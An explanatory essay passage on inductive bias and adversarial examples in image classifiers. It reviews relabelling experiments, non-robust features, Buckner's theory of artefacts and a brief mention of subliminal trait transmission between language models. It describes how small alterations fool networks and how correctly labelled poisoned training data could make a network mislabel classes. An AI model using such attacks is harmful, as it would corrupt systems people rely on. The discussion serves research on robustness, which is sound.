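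The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the correct function was simple, but both networks did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also generalised worse when the researchers drew the initial weights from a wider range. These results are better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the bias while keeping the network's design and the data the same. An earlier version of the study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), reviews several other ways of looking for the bias in functions of this kind and reports that it appeared with all of them.

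The file-compression score depends on a choice of description, such as the order of the 128 answers. But how often random weights produce a given function is a fact about the network, whatever score researchers use. The network may therefore seem to provide the objective standard of simplicity that philosophers couldn't find.

But that fact depends on how engineers build the network and present the data to it. If an engineer haphazardly picks 64 of the 128 combinations and swaps "yes" and "no" in their labels, a function that originally returned yes in every case will look like a random string, and the network will learn it badly. The swap loses no information, since anyone who knows which combinations were picked can undo it, just as anyone can translate from grue and bleen to green and blue. So the network has a built-in language, and it learns well when its users describe the world in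 a way that suits that language.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that success on many scientific problems shows that neural networks' bias reflects something deep about nature. This may be true, but engineers also choose the encodings and the problems, and they tend to publish the combinations that work. The experiments show that networks succeed on targets that are simple in the network's own terms, but not how many of the questions people care about have such targets.

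### When the simple rule is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity can favour the compression grid as easily as the fur. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends being suspicious of simple solutions to difficult problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce good vision, and engineers worked on it for decades, so a trivial rule that seems to recognise objects is probably exploiting a peculiarity of the dataset. The paper proposes training a very small network first. If even it does well, the data probably contain a shortcut.

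Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, discuss a classifier that seemed to pick out criminals from portraits with high accuracy. Critics found that it was mostly detecting whether people frowned. Deng and Varzi argue that learning theory relies on Occam's razor to answer Goodman, and that this confuses the simplest hypothesis with the one most likely to lead to the truth. Their criticism is fair for much practice but less fair to the theory, since the guarantees that Sterkenburg describes would hold equally for a small set of complicated rules.

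A network's bias toward simple functions also doesn't ensure that a language model will propose simple explanations, because a simple function of the input can still output a needlessly complicated theory. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, facts about imaginary categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain some observations. In a real-world version of the task, the best answer might be "all rodents are mammals", and a weaker answer would be "all rats are mammals" together with "all squirrels are mammals". The models did well when one hypothesis was enough and the categories had a shallow structure. In harder cases, they often explained all the observations but used more hypotheses than necessary.

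### Shape and texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported a bias that seemed more specific. They used software to make images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface patterns of a chair. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the object the texture came from, while people tended to name the one the shape came from. Many researchers concluded that *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, are inherently biased towards texture.

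In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class a stronger signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when the two conflict, and the network may still depend heavily on the other cue.

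Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They showed 800 photographs in 16 categories to 20 people, for a fifth of a second each, and gave them to several networks. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

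| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, depended most on local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that Geirhos's experiment may have detected this dependence rather than a preference for texture. But reducing texture still lowered the accuracy of the network with basic training by about a fifth, and that of people by only about 2%, so a weaker form of the older claim that networks rely on texture more than people do still holds. The method has limits. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and the researchers selected most of the photographs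 because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence.

The two ResNet-50 rows describe the same design, so most of the difference between them comes from training. The bias also varies with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on other collections, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. Texture is useful in satellite images because a ploughed field, for example, has no characteristic outline, and its texture is much of what distinguishes it from a housing estate. A general rule that shape is a better basis for induction than texture would be wrong for these images.

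(The textures in these experiments are visible to people. They are not the faint patterns that an adversary can reverse, and a network could rely on visible shapes and still use many non-robust features.)

### Does success justify a bias?

One could argue that a bias needs no justification beyond that it works. If networks favour functions that are usually right, their predictions are reliable, and a person can trust them without knowing why the bias suits the world, much as people trust their own eyesight.

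But "it works" describes only past cases, and a different bias can fit those cases equally well. If every picture so far has had a red corner, a bias towards simple functions has the same record as one that favours those functions on red-cornered pictures and their twins on yellow-cornered ones. Rejecting the second bias as needlessly complicated uses a preference for simplicity to defend a preference for simplicity. Goodman would have accepted this circularity, since he thought that rules and accepted practice could only support each other, but the record provides no independent reason to prefer the first bias.

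The model-relative view that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend is more modest. A bias is an assumption about the problem, and the mathematics shows what follows if the assumption is true. Mingard's experiments show that the assumption can be false, because the bias that helps with simple targets is nearly useless for very complex ones. Success on a task is evidence that the assumption holds for tasks of that kind, and the evidence is stronger if the pictures came from many sources and varied in many ways.

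This evidence supports relying on faint textures as well as visible fur, since the same training process selected both. A critic of non-robust features therefore can't accept a network's success as a reason to trust its bias and then reject the textures merely because they are hard to see. The critic needs evidence that the textures give wrong predictions in cases where the fur gives right ones, or that the textures are artifacts of the network rather than properties of the animals.

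## Non-robust features as real patterns in the data

Until 2019, most researchers treated adversarial examples as defects in the networks. Some suspected that networks were learning chance regularities in the training pictures that don't recur in new ones. Others attributed the examples to the number of values in a picture, which can leave almost every picture close to a boundary between two labels. Under either explanation, engineers could hope to remove the defect without losing accuracy.

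Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned real patterns in the data. They wrote that a tail or an ear is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". If they are right, the altered panda image may contain patterns that people can't see but that predict gibbons in ordinary photographs.

In a reply to their critics, Engstrom and colleagues, the same team, describe two possible worlds. In World 1, a network is sensitive to certain changes for no good reason, and an adversary exploits that sensitivity. In World 2, the adversary exploits features that help the network with ordinary pictures. One can test which world we live in by training a new network on pictures in which only the adversary's alterations indicate the label. In World 1, the new network should learn nothing useful about ordinary pictures.

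### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Step by step, the team's relabelling experiment goes like this:

1. Train a standard network on the CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each picture.
3. Alter the picture in 100 small steps that raise the network's confidence in the target class, keeping the total change within a Euclidean length of 0.5.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
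5. Train a new network from random weights on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, moves each number by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. So to a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues picked the targets at random in one version and used the next class on CIFAR-10's alphabetical list in the other. In the second version, every cat became a "deer", and every truck, the last class on the list, became an "airplane". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine kinds of animal. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

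| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a network could score about 58% by always answering "dog". But the new network is very unlikely to have learned this from the fixed-target pictures, in which the dogs are labeled "cat".

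The fixed-target version has lower scores but is the stronger test. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an adversary can move by at most 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them, but the alterations push it 0.1 towards each new label, so the correlation rises to 0.1. A new network could learn from that small correlation and then use the robust feature to tell cats from dogs. If every cat is instead relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the alterations raise it only to −0.9. A network that relied on the feature would then get every ordinary picture wrong.

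Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this happens in practice. Goh took ten weighted sums of pixel values from a robust linear classifier and trained a simple model on only those features, using the random-target pictures. The model scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3% (the 88% Goh cites is for Restricted ImageNet), so these ten features alone could account for more than a third of it. The true share might be larger, since a deep network can use robust features that are not weighted sums.

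With fixed targets, the same model scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no evidence of leakage there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about random targets and said this worry was one reason they designed the fixed-target version.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested alterations that carry little useful non-robust information. They repeated the fixed-target experiment with alterations designed to fool a robust network, which is hard to fool with small changes. They then scored the new networks separately against the true labels and the shifted labels, under which a cat counts as a "deer".

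| Alterations designed to fool | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| A standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| A robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the second case, the new network learned that animals with whiskers and pointed ears are called "deer", as a person would from the same pictures. In the first case, it could have fitted many of its training pictures by learning the same thing, but it mostly used the faint patterns instead.

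Nakkiran points out that an attacker can exploit this preference by making the same alterations but keeping the correct labels, so that nothing looks wrong. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on those pictures should call ordinary cats "birds" and ordinary dogs "deer", and make this kind of shift 43.7% of the time.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) suggests why standard training might favour the faint patterns. It proves that, on artificial data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones, standard training makes a simple type of network learn mainly the non-robust features. The proof does not establish whether photographs resemble this data.

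### Filtering the pictures

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should make networks more robust without any change to the training method. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in a further experiment.

They first trained a robust network by *adversarial training*, which replaces the training pictures at every step with the most damaging slightly altered versions and keeps the correct labels. For each picture x in CIFAR-10, they then took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values as x in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They gave the result x's label and added it to a new training set. This was meant to keep the features that the robust network uses and make all the others useless, because they would come from an unrelated picture.

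Finally, they trained a network on the new set in the ordinary way. As a control, they used the same procedure to build another set from a standard network's features. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and on the same pictures after an adversary changed each one by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
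| Ordinary pictures, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust network's features, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard network's features, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the filtered pictures produced a network that resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks, while a network trained on ordinary pictures resisted about one in twenty. Both networks were trained the same way, so the pictures must have made the difference. This counts against any theory that adversarial examples come entirely from the way engineers train networks. But the filtered pictures gave much less protection than adversarial training did, and researchers took several years to find a good explanation for the gap.

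### Why the same alteration fools different networks

If an adversarial alteration to a picture adds a pattern that really predicts the target class, other networks trained on similar pictures for the same purpose will probably have learned that pattern too. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, which is puzzling if each network has its own defects.

This led Ilyas and colleagues to predict that some network designs would be better than others at learning the particular non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Those designs should score higher after training on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. When trained normally, they should also be easier to fool with alterations aimed at a ResNet-50. The team tested five designs, and those with higher scores were fooled more often by these alterations.

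Five designs is a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could produce the same ordering. But a theory of defects peculiar to each network gives no reason to expect this ordering.

### Is the new network only a copy?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a more mundane explanation. Which alterations succeed depends on the original network, so the altered pictures and their labels contain information about that network. The new network may simply learn to imitate the original by training on them. Engineers call this *distillation* and often use it to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one.

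Wallace left out the alterations to show that they aren't essential. A network trained only briefly on CIFAR-10 got about 63% of the test pictures right. Wallace ran it on the 50,000 training pictures, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

Wallace also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and had it label photographs of clothes as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of real digits, although it had never seen one in training.

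These results show that a network can learn a lot from labels that look absurd. Engstrom and colleagues replied that Wallace's explanation is close to their own. Their experiment works even when the new network has a different design from the original, so the new network can't be copying the original's weights. It must be learning the same features, and those features must predict the labels of ordinary pictures, or a network that relied on them would do badly. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that Wallace's briefly trained network associated green backgrounds with frogs. It would then label a horse in a field "frog", and a new network trained on such mistakes would learn that green goes with "frog", which is often true.

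A green background is easy to see and hard for a small change to remove, so robust features may explain much of Wallace's 49.7%. The result shows that success after training on wrong labels is not enough to prove that a network used non-robust features, but it doesn't show that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures contained useful ones. The fixed-target experiment provides the missing evidence, because in it all the features people can see point to the wrong class.

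Later mathematics makes the copying easier to follow. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study networks with one hidden layer and two labels, +1 and −1. They assume that the training pictures, treated as lists of numbers, are almost at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem then implies that a fully trained network labels a new picture z by the sign of

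s(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z)

Here xₙ is a training picture, yₙ is its label, λₙ is a positive weight, and the dot means multiplying the two pictures number by number and adding up the results. In effect, the network compares z with every training picture and adds up their labels, weighting each label by λₙ and by the result of the comparison.

Write v for the weighted sum of training pictures Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, so that s(z) is v · z. An adversary who wants the label t should move a picture in the direction t × v, since this changes the score fastest. With a limit of ε on the length of the change, the best alteration is

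ε × t × v / ‖v‖

The alteration looks like noise, but it is a faint blend of all the training pictures, with one class added and the other subtracted. Now train a new network on the altered pictures xₙ + ε tₙ v / ‖v‖ with their new labels tₙ. The same theorem applies to it, with new weights λ′ₙ. Its score for z, divided by the sum of those weights, is

Σ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) / Σ λ′ₙ + ε × s(z) / ‖v‖

The left-hand term comes from the pictures with their wrong labels. The right-hand term comes from the alterations and always has the same sign as the original network's score. The new labels drop out of the right-hand term because each alteration contains a factor tₙ, the label supplies another, and tₙ × tₙ = 1. When the targets are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For example, 10,000 contributions of equal size and random sign typically add up to about 100, while 10,000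 with the same sign add up to 10,000. So the right-hand term can outweigh the left-hand one even if each alteration is faint.

The theorem requires much smaller alterations than researchers normally use, and real networks have many layers. In the same paper's experiments, deep networks on CIFAR-10 reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, later extended the result to wide two-layer networks and to any distribution of data.

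Another of their experiments supports Wallace. They trained a network on pictures of random noise with random labels, so it could only memorise, because there was no pattern to find. They then altered fresh noise pictures to fool that network and trained a new network on them. With 10,000 values per picture and 10,000 altered pictures, the new network gave 99% of the original noise pictures their random labels. Alterations can evidently transmit whatever a network has learned, including things that are true only of its training set.

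Something similar happens in language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) discusses cases in which one model passes a liking for a particular animal to another through training data, even though researchers have removed every explicit reference to the animal. The two models need not share starting weights, an architecture or a training corpus. The liking is a trait of the model that produced the data, so its transmission is not evidence about animals.

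Wallace was right about how the information reaches the new network, but the CIFAR-10 result is possible only if the original network had also learned something that holds beyond its own training pictures. In the noise experiment, the new network reproduced arbitrary labels on pictures that the original had memorised, and no network could have predicted the random labels of further noise pictures. On CIFAR-10, the new network correctly labelled test pictures that neither network had trained on.

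### Alterations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran showed that an adversary can also fool a network without using any such pattern. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He then altered pictures so that the target network gave the wrong label while the other ten, on average, still gave the right one. This should rule out patterns that all the networks had learned from the data and leave only weaknesses specific to the target.

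The alterations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary alterations of the same size. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of alteration.

| Alterations | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 27.3% |
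| Designed to fool only the target network | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his alterations, the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes. It scored below the 10% expected from guessing because it had learned the shifted labels from the visible contents of the pictures. (He allowed changes of length 2.5, five times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used, so the ordinary figures in the two studies aren't directly comparable.)

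The target network labels Nakkiran's pictures, just as it labels the ordinary altered pictures. If any large set of pictures labelled by a network were enough to copy it, as Wallace's explanation implies, Nakkiran's should have worked too. Engstrom and colleagues make this point, and add that his pictures fit the pattern they had found across network designs, in which alterations that don't transfer to other networks also don't work as training data.

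Nakkiran's other example is a dataset with no non-robust features, by any definition he would accept as reasonable. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates the two classes, and an adversary would have to change every pixel a lot to disguise it. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

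Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing defects therefore won't be enough to get rid of them all. Nakkiran agrees that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others don't, and that the usual method of attack finds features. But his examples show that a small change can fool a network without containing a genuine sign of the wrong class.

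### Separating features from bugs

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a measure to determine which explanation applies to an individual adversarial example. They use the term *adversarial bugs* only for examples that don't work by adding or removing predictive features of the data.

The measure uses four further copies of the attacked network, trained from different starting weights. For both the original picture and the altered one, it averages the probabilities that the copies assign to each class. It then takes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is 0 when they are identical, and divides it by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes involved. Suppose altering a cat to look like a deer moves the average by 0.72, and ordinary cats and deer are typically 0.80 apart. The score is 0.9, which means the alteration changed the copies'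 outputs almost as much as replacing the cat with a deer would have. A score near 0 means that the alteration affected only the network under attack.

The measure rests on the assumption that whatever several copies share comes from the data. Crawford and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by repeating the older experiments. New networks trained on ordinary alterations reached an accuracy of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Those trained on alterations made by Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

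For the second check, they applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the images. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary false labels remained, compared with 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method. The attacked network was trained on images changed in these ways, so it should have learned to rely on features that survive such changes.

Crawford and colleagues then counted how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10, and so were probably bugs. They compared standard training with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly.

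| Largest change to any value | Probable bugs, standard training | Probable bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common when the adversary can make only tiny changes. When the limit is 8/255, a common choice in this research, nearly every successful attack alters features that the other copies also use. Nakkiran's bugs still exist at that size, but an adversary who isn't looking for them rarely produces one.

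The comparison between the columns is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of probable bugs under the weaker attacks, but it did not make the features that the copies shared any harder to alter. An adversary needed a change with an average length of 0.38 to alter them, the same as with standard training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

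According to Crawford and colleagues, filtered pictures protect a network less than adversarial training does because they still contain useful non-robust features. In their replication, an adversarially trained network withstood 61.6% of attacks at 8/255, and a network trained on filtered pictures withstood 2.0%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the second network scored low enough (below 0.10) to suggest that they exploited bugs. Most exploited features that other networks trained on the filtered pictures had also learned.

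As a further check, the researchers repeated the filtering procedure with the network trained on the filtered pictures. The resulting pictures looked more like the unrelated pictures the procedure started from than like the classes on their labels, as happens with a standard network. If the network had used only robust features, they would have looked like the labeled classes.

Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a picture with robust features also contains non-robust ones, and standard training can use either. This undermines the 2019 description of the filtered set as having no useful non-robust features. The experiment still shows that changing the pictures can make a network more robust, but it didn't cleanly separate the robust information in a photograph from the non-robust.

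The measure can't show that a shared feature comes from the data alone. All the copies have the same design and training method, and so the same inductive bias, which might give them the same quirk. Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption will probably fail for some designs and datasets.

### New pictures from the same source

Despite these qualifications, the fixed-target result shows that some non-robust features are projectible, at least to new pictures from the same source. The original network found faint patterns in its training pictures, the alterations added those patterns to the new network's training pictures, and the new network used them to label pictures that neither network had trained on. It was right 43.7% of the time, even though learning from the visible contents of its training pictures would have led it to the wrong labels. Neither chance regularities in the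 training set nor bugs could have produced that score.

The result also holds on a second test set, which another team collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. Networks generally do somewhat worse on these new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues report that their networks scored 55% on them after random-target training and 44% after fixed-target training, which was better than the usual drop would predict.

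Useful non-robust features also occur in medical images, not only in photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images. The new networks did well above chance on all five. They reached 59% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where chance is 11%, and 82% on a test for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Because the targets were random, some robust features may have contributed to these results. But discouraging networks from using non-robust features also lowered their accuracy on ordinary test images, from 88.55% to 76.08% for the tissue images.

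All this evidence comes from pictures that resemble the training pictures, and a feature's twin would have passed the same tests. If the original network had learned the twin of a faint texture from red-cornered pictures, alterations too small to turn a red corner yellow would strengthen or weaken the texture just as before. The new network would learn equally well from the altered pictures and score equally well on red-cornered test pictures.

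A change in the source of the images can be much more ordinary than a yellow corner. Mouton and colleagues blurred their test images, added noise, changed the contrast and compressed them. On the tissue images, the standard network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, and the robust network's from 76.08% to 45.78%. The networks trained only on altered images with random targets dropped to just above chance on most of the datasets, but still did well on the pneumonia test.

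## Non-robust features as artefacts of the network

The relabelling experiments show that some non-robust features predict the labels of new pictures from the same source, but they don't show where those features come from. A faint pattern might belong to the animal in the photograph, or it might arise from the way a camera records the animal, a file format stores the picture or a network processes it. In two papers from 2020, Buckner argues that researchers can't decide how much to rely on such patterns until they know where the patterns come from.

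### A route that Quine did not take

Quine thought evolution had given people a sense of similarity that suits induction. Buckner points out that this is a reason to begin science with the features people notice, but it doesn't show that other features would serve science worse. Neural networks offer a different starting point, because they can search a much wider range of features than human senses evolved to detect. Buckner thinks even Quine would probably have accepted those features if scientists could predict and control more by using them.

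If nobody can grasp a feature, an explanation that mentions it might not give us understanding or ever feel satisfying. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, replies that being easy to grasp is only one virtue of an explanation. Explanations can also be precise, accurate, insensitive to background conditions and well connected to other theories, and those that use features nobody can grasp may do well on all of these. Buckner (2021) adds that scientists could hardly justify avoiding such features without "a flat-footed form of anthropocentrism".

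Buckner's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain. On its first entry in the field's main competition, DeepMind's network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold may rely on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole chain that resemble non-robust features, and he asks readers to suppose this for the sake of argument.

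By late 2020, AlphaFold had improved so much that its second version predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But this success doesn't show that AlphaFold uses anything like a non-robust feature. Much of its information comes from a pattern biologists already understood. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together over evolution, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

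The fingerprints come from separate research. Pablo Gainza and colleagues trained networks on the surfaces of folded proteins to predict what those proteins would bind to. In 2023 the group used learned fingerprints to design new proteins that bound to chosen targets, including the spike protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. The fingerprints are a good example of learned patterns that scientists can use, but they are not evidence about how AlphaFold predicts folds.

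### Patterns that an instrument helps to make

Buckner thinks the patterns in adversarial examples could be artefacts, a possibility that researchers have tended to leave out by asking only whether the patterns are signal or noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern that an instrument and the world produce together. Some of the patterns are predictive in new pictures, which suggests they aren't noise, but they could still be artefacts, because artefacts can carry information. Artefacts easily mislead people who don't know how they arise.

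The horn of a passing train is an example. Suppose the horn sounds at 400 Hz and the train travels at 30 metres per second. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so a person beside the track hears about 439 Hz as the train approaches and 368 Hz as it moves away. Someone who has never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn changed its note. Someone who knows about it can work out the train's speed from the two pitches:

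v = 340 × (439 − 368) / (439 + 368) ≈ 30 metres per second

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens in a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, and smooth waves can't reproduce a sudden jump exactly. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to +1, stays there for a while and then drops back. Its approximation with n waves is

(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)]

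Just after the jump, this sum rises above +1. With 5 waves it peaks at about 1.18, 10% of the way along the flat stretch. With 125 waves it still peaks at about 1.18, but only 0.4% of the way along. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump, but not for estimating the signal's height.

Buckner also describes an artefact of his own brain. When he lived in Germany, cycling through one forest on sunny days regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision, because the sunlight flickered through the trees. He had no visual migraines anywhere else in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though nobody would call it a property of the forest.

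An artefact can thus be projectible. The aura would keep predicting the forest as long as the trees, the sun and Buckner's brain behaved as before. Because we know its cause, we can say when the prediction will fail, such as on a cloudy day or for another cyclist. Without that knowledge, Buckner would have had only a record of past successes, and researchers have no more than that for most non-robust features.

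### The bird and the film director

Buckner gives two reasons not to dismiss non-robust features as artefacts just because people can't see them. The first is that they may be real patterns that take different senses to detect. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell in the eye, while most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to a person may be striking to a bird and may explain why a mating display works, so it would be odd to call its colours an artefact of the bird's eye.

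His other reason is that the word "artefact" is hard to define. People often use it for unwanted patterns introduced by processing, but whether a pattern is unwanted depends on a person's purpose. J. J. Abrams intended the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film to suggest a bright future, so Buckner says they aren't artefacts in that film. The Gibbs overshoot could help a doctor pick out the phases of a heartbeat, but it could cause a serious mistake if someone used it to read the heart's voltage and calibrate a pacemaker.

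Where a pattern comes from is a separate question from whether it is useful. A lens flare is produced by the lens, but whether it spoils the picture depends on what the director wants. Neither its origin nor its value depends on how easily people notice it. Likewise, we can ask where a learned feature comes from and whether it suits a given task without asking whether anyone can see it.

But we can't call a feature an artefact merely because an instrument helped produce it. A network computes all its features, including furriness, just as the bird's eye helps produce every colour the bird sees. A better test is whether the feature remains when the instrument changes. The compression grid in our earlier example stays in the file whichever network processes it, but disappears if the website saves its pictures differently, so it is an artefact of the file format, not of the network. The fur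 texture doesn't depend on either, provided the camera is sharp enough to record it.

### How to recognise an artefact

Buckner wants researchers to sort learned features into types and find out what causes each. As a precedent, he cites the faint checkerboard pattern that covered the images made by the first networks to generate realistic photographs. Researchers traced the pattern to the way the networks enlarged images, in steps of a fixed length, and greatly reduced it by enlarging them differently.

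His taxonomy would first separate predictive features from those that aren't, then divide the predictive ones into those that people can make out and those they can't. Finally, it would divide the predictive features that people can't make out into artefacts and patterns in the data. He begins this last division with the containments and ensembles that Goh described. He suggests that scientists might want to keep ensembles but could always replace a containment with the useful feature inside it.

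This is sound advice about which features to keep, but it doesn't identify artefacts. A containment is gerrymandered however it came about, while an artefact may have a single, well-understood cause. (Buckner also describes an ensemble as robust. Goh offered it as an example of a useful feature that isn't.)

Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, proposes a later taxonomy based on the shape of the data. Some features identify the cluster of inputs a case belongs to, and others locate it within the cluster. "Surface" features respond to predictive regularities in the form of the input, and Brill suggests that non-robust features may be among these. The compression grid would fit this description well. Springer and colleagues found, however, that at least some non-robust features are fragments of patterns that people recognise.

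Buckner's next proposal comes from sociology. Because no single survey method is fully trustworthy, sociologists ask the same question in several ways and have more confidence in an answer that keeps coming up. Researchers could similarly train networks of many designs on the same data and treat a feature that appears in all of them as less likely to be an artefact. Buckner admits that they would first need to know which differences in design matter. Changing the network also wouldn't remove a pattern that comes from the file format.

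The preprint adds a test based on intervention, because scientists usually want to control things as well as predict them. Medication might get rid of Buckner's aura, but it wouldn't change the forest. By contrast, if manipulating an interaction fingerprint reliably changed how a protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not just an artefact. The proteins that Gainza's group designed provide this kind of evidence, but for binding rather than folding.

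Buckner suspects that this test is too strict to be a requirement. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, but the barometer still predicts it. Likewise, editing a photograph of a dog doesn't change the dog, so every feature of the photograph would fail the test. Changing the suspected cause of a feature is more informative. For example, the texture comes from fur if clipping the dog's coat removes it from new photographs, and the grid comes from the file format if saving new photographs without compression removes it.

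### Strange errors

Some philosophers have taken up Buckner's proposal because of the consequences a network's mistakes can have. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, define a *strange error* as one that results from a difference in the input that people overlook or consider irrelevant, and that people who knew the right answer would find wildly wrong. Their best-known example is calling the panda a gibbon. Unaltered photographs can also cause strange errors, without any adversary.

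They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger sorts pictures of cubes from other pictures and is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should make us less confident in Roger's other judgments about cubes, despite his excellent score.

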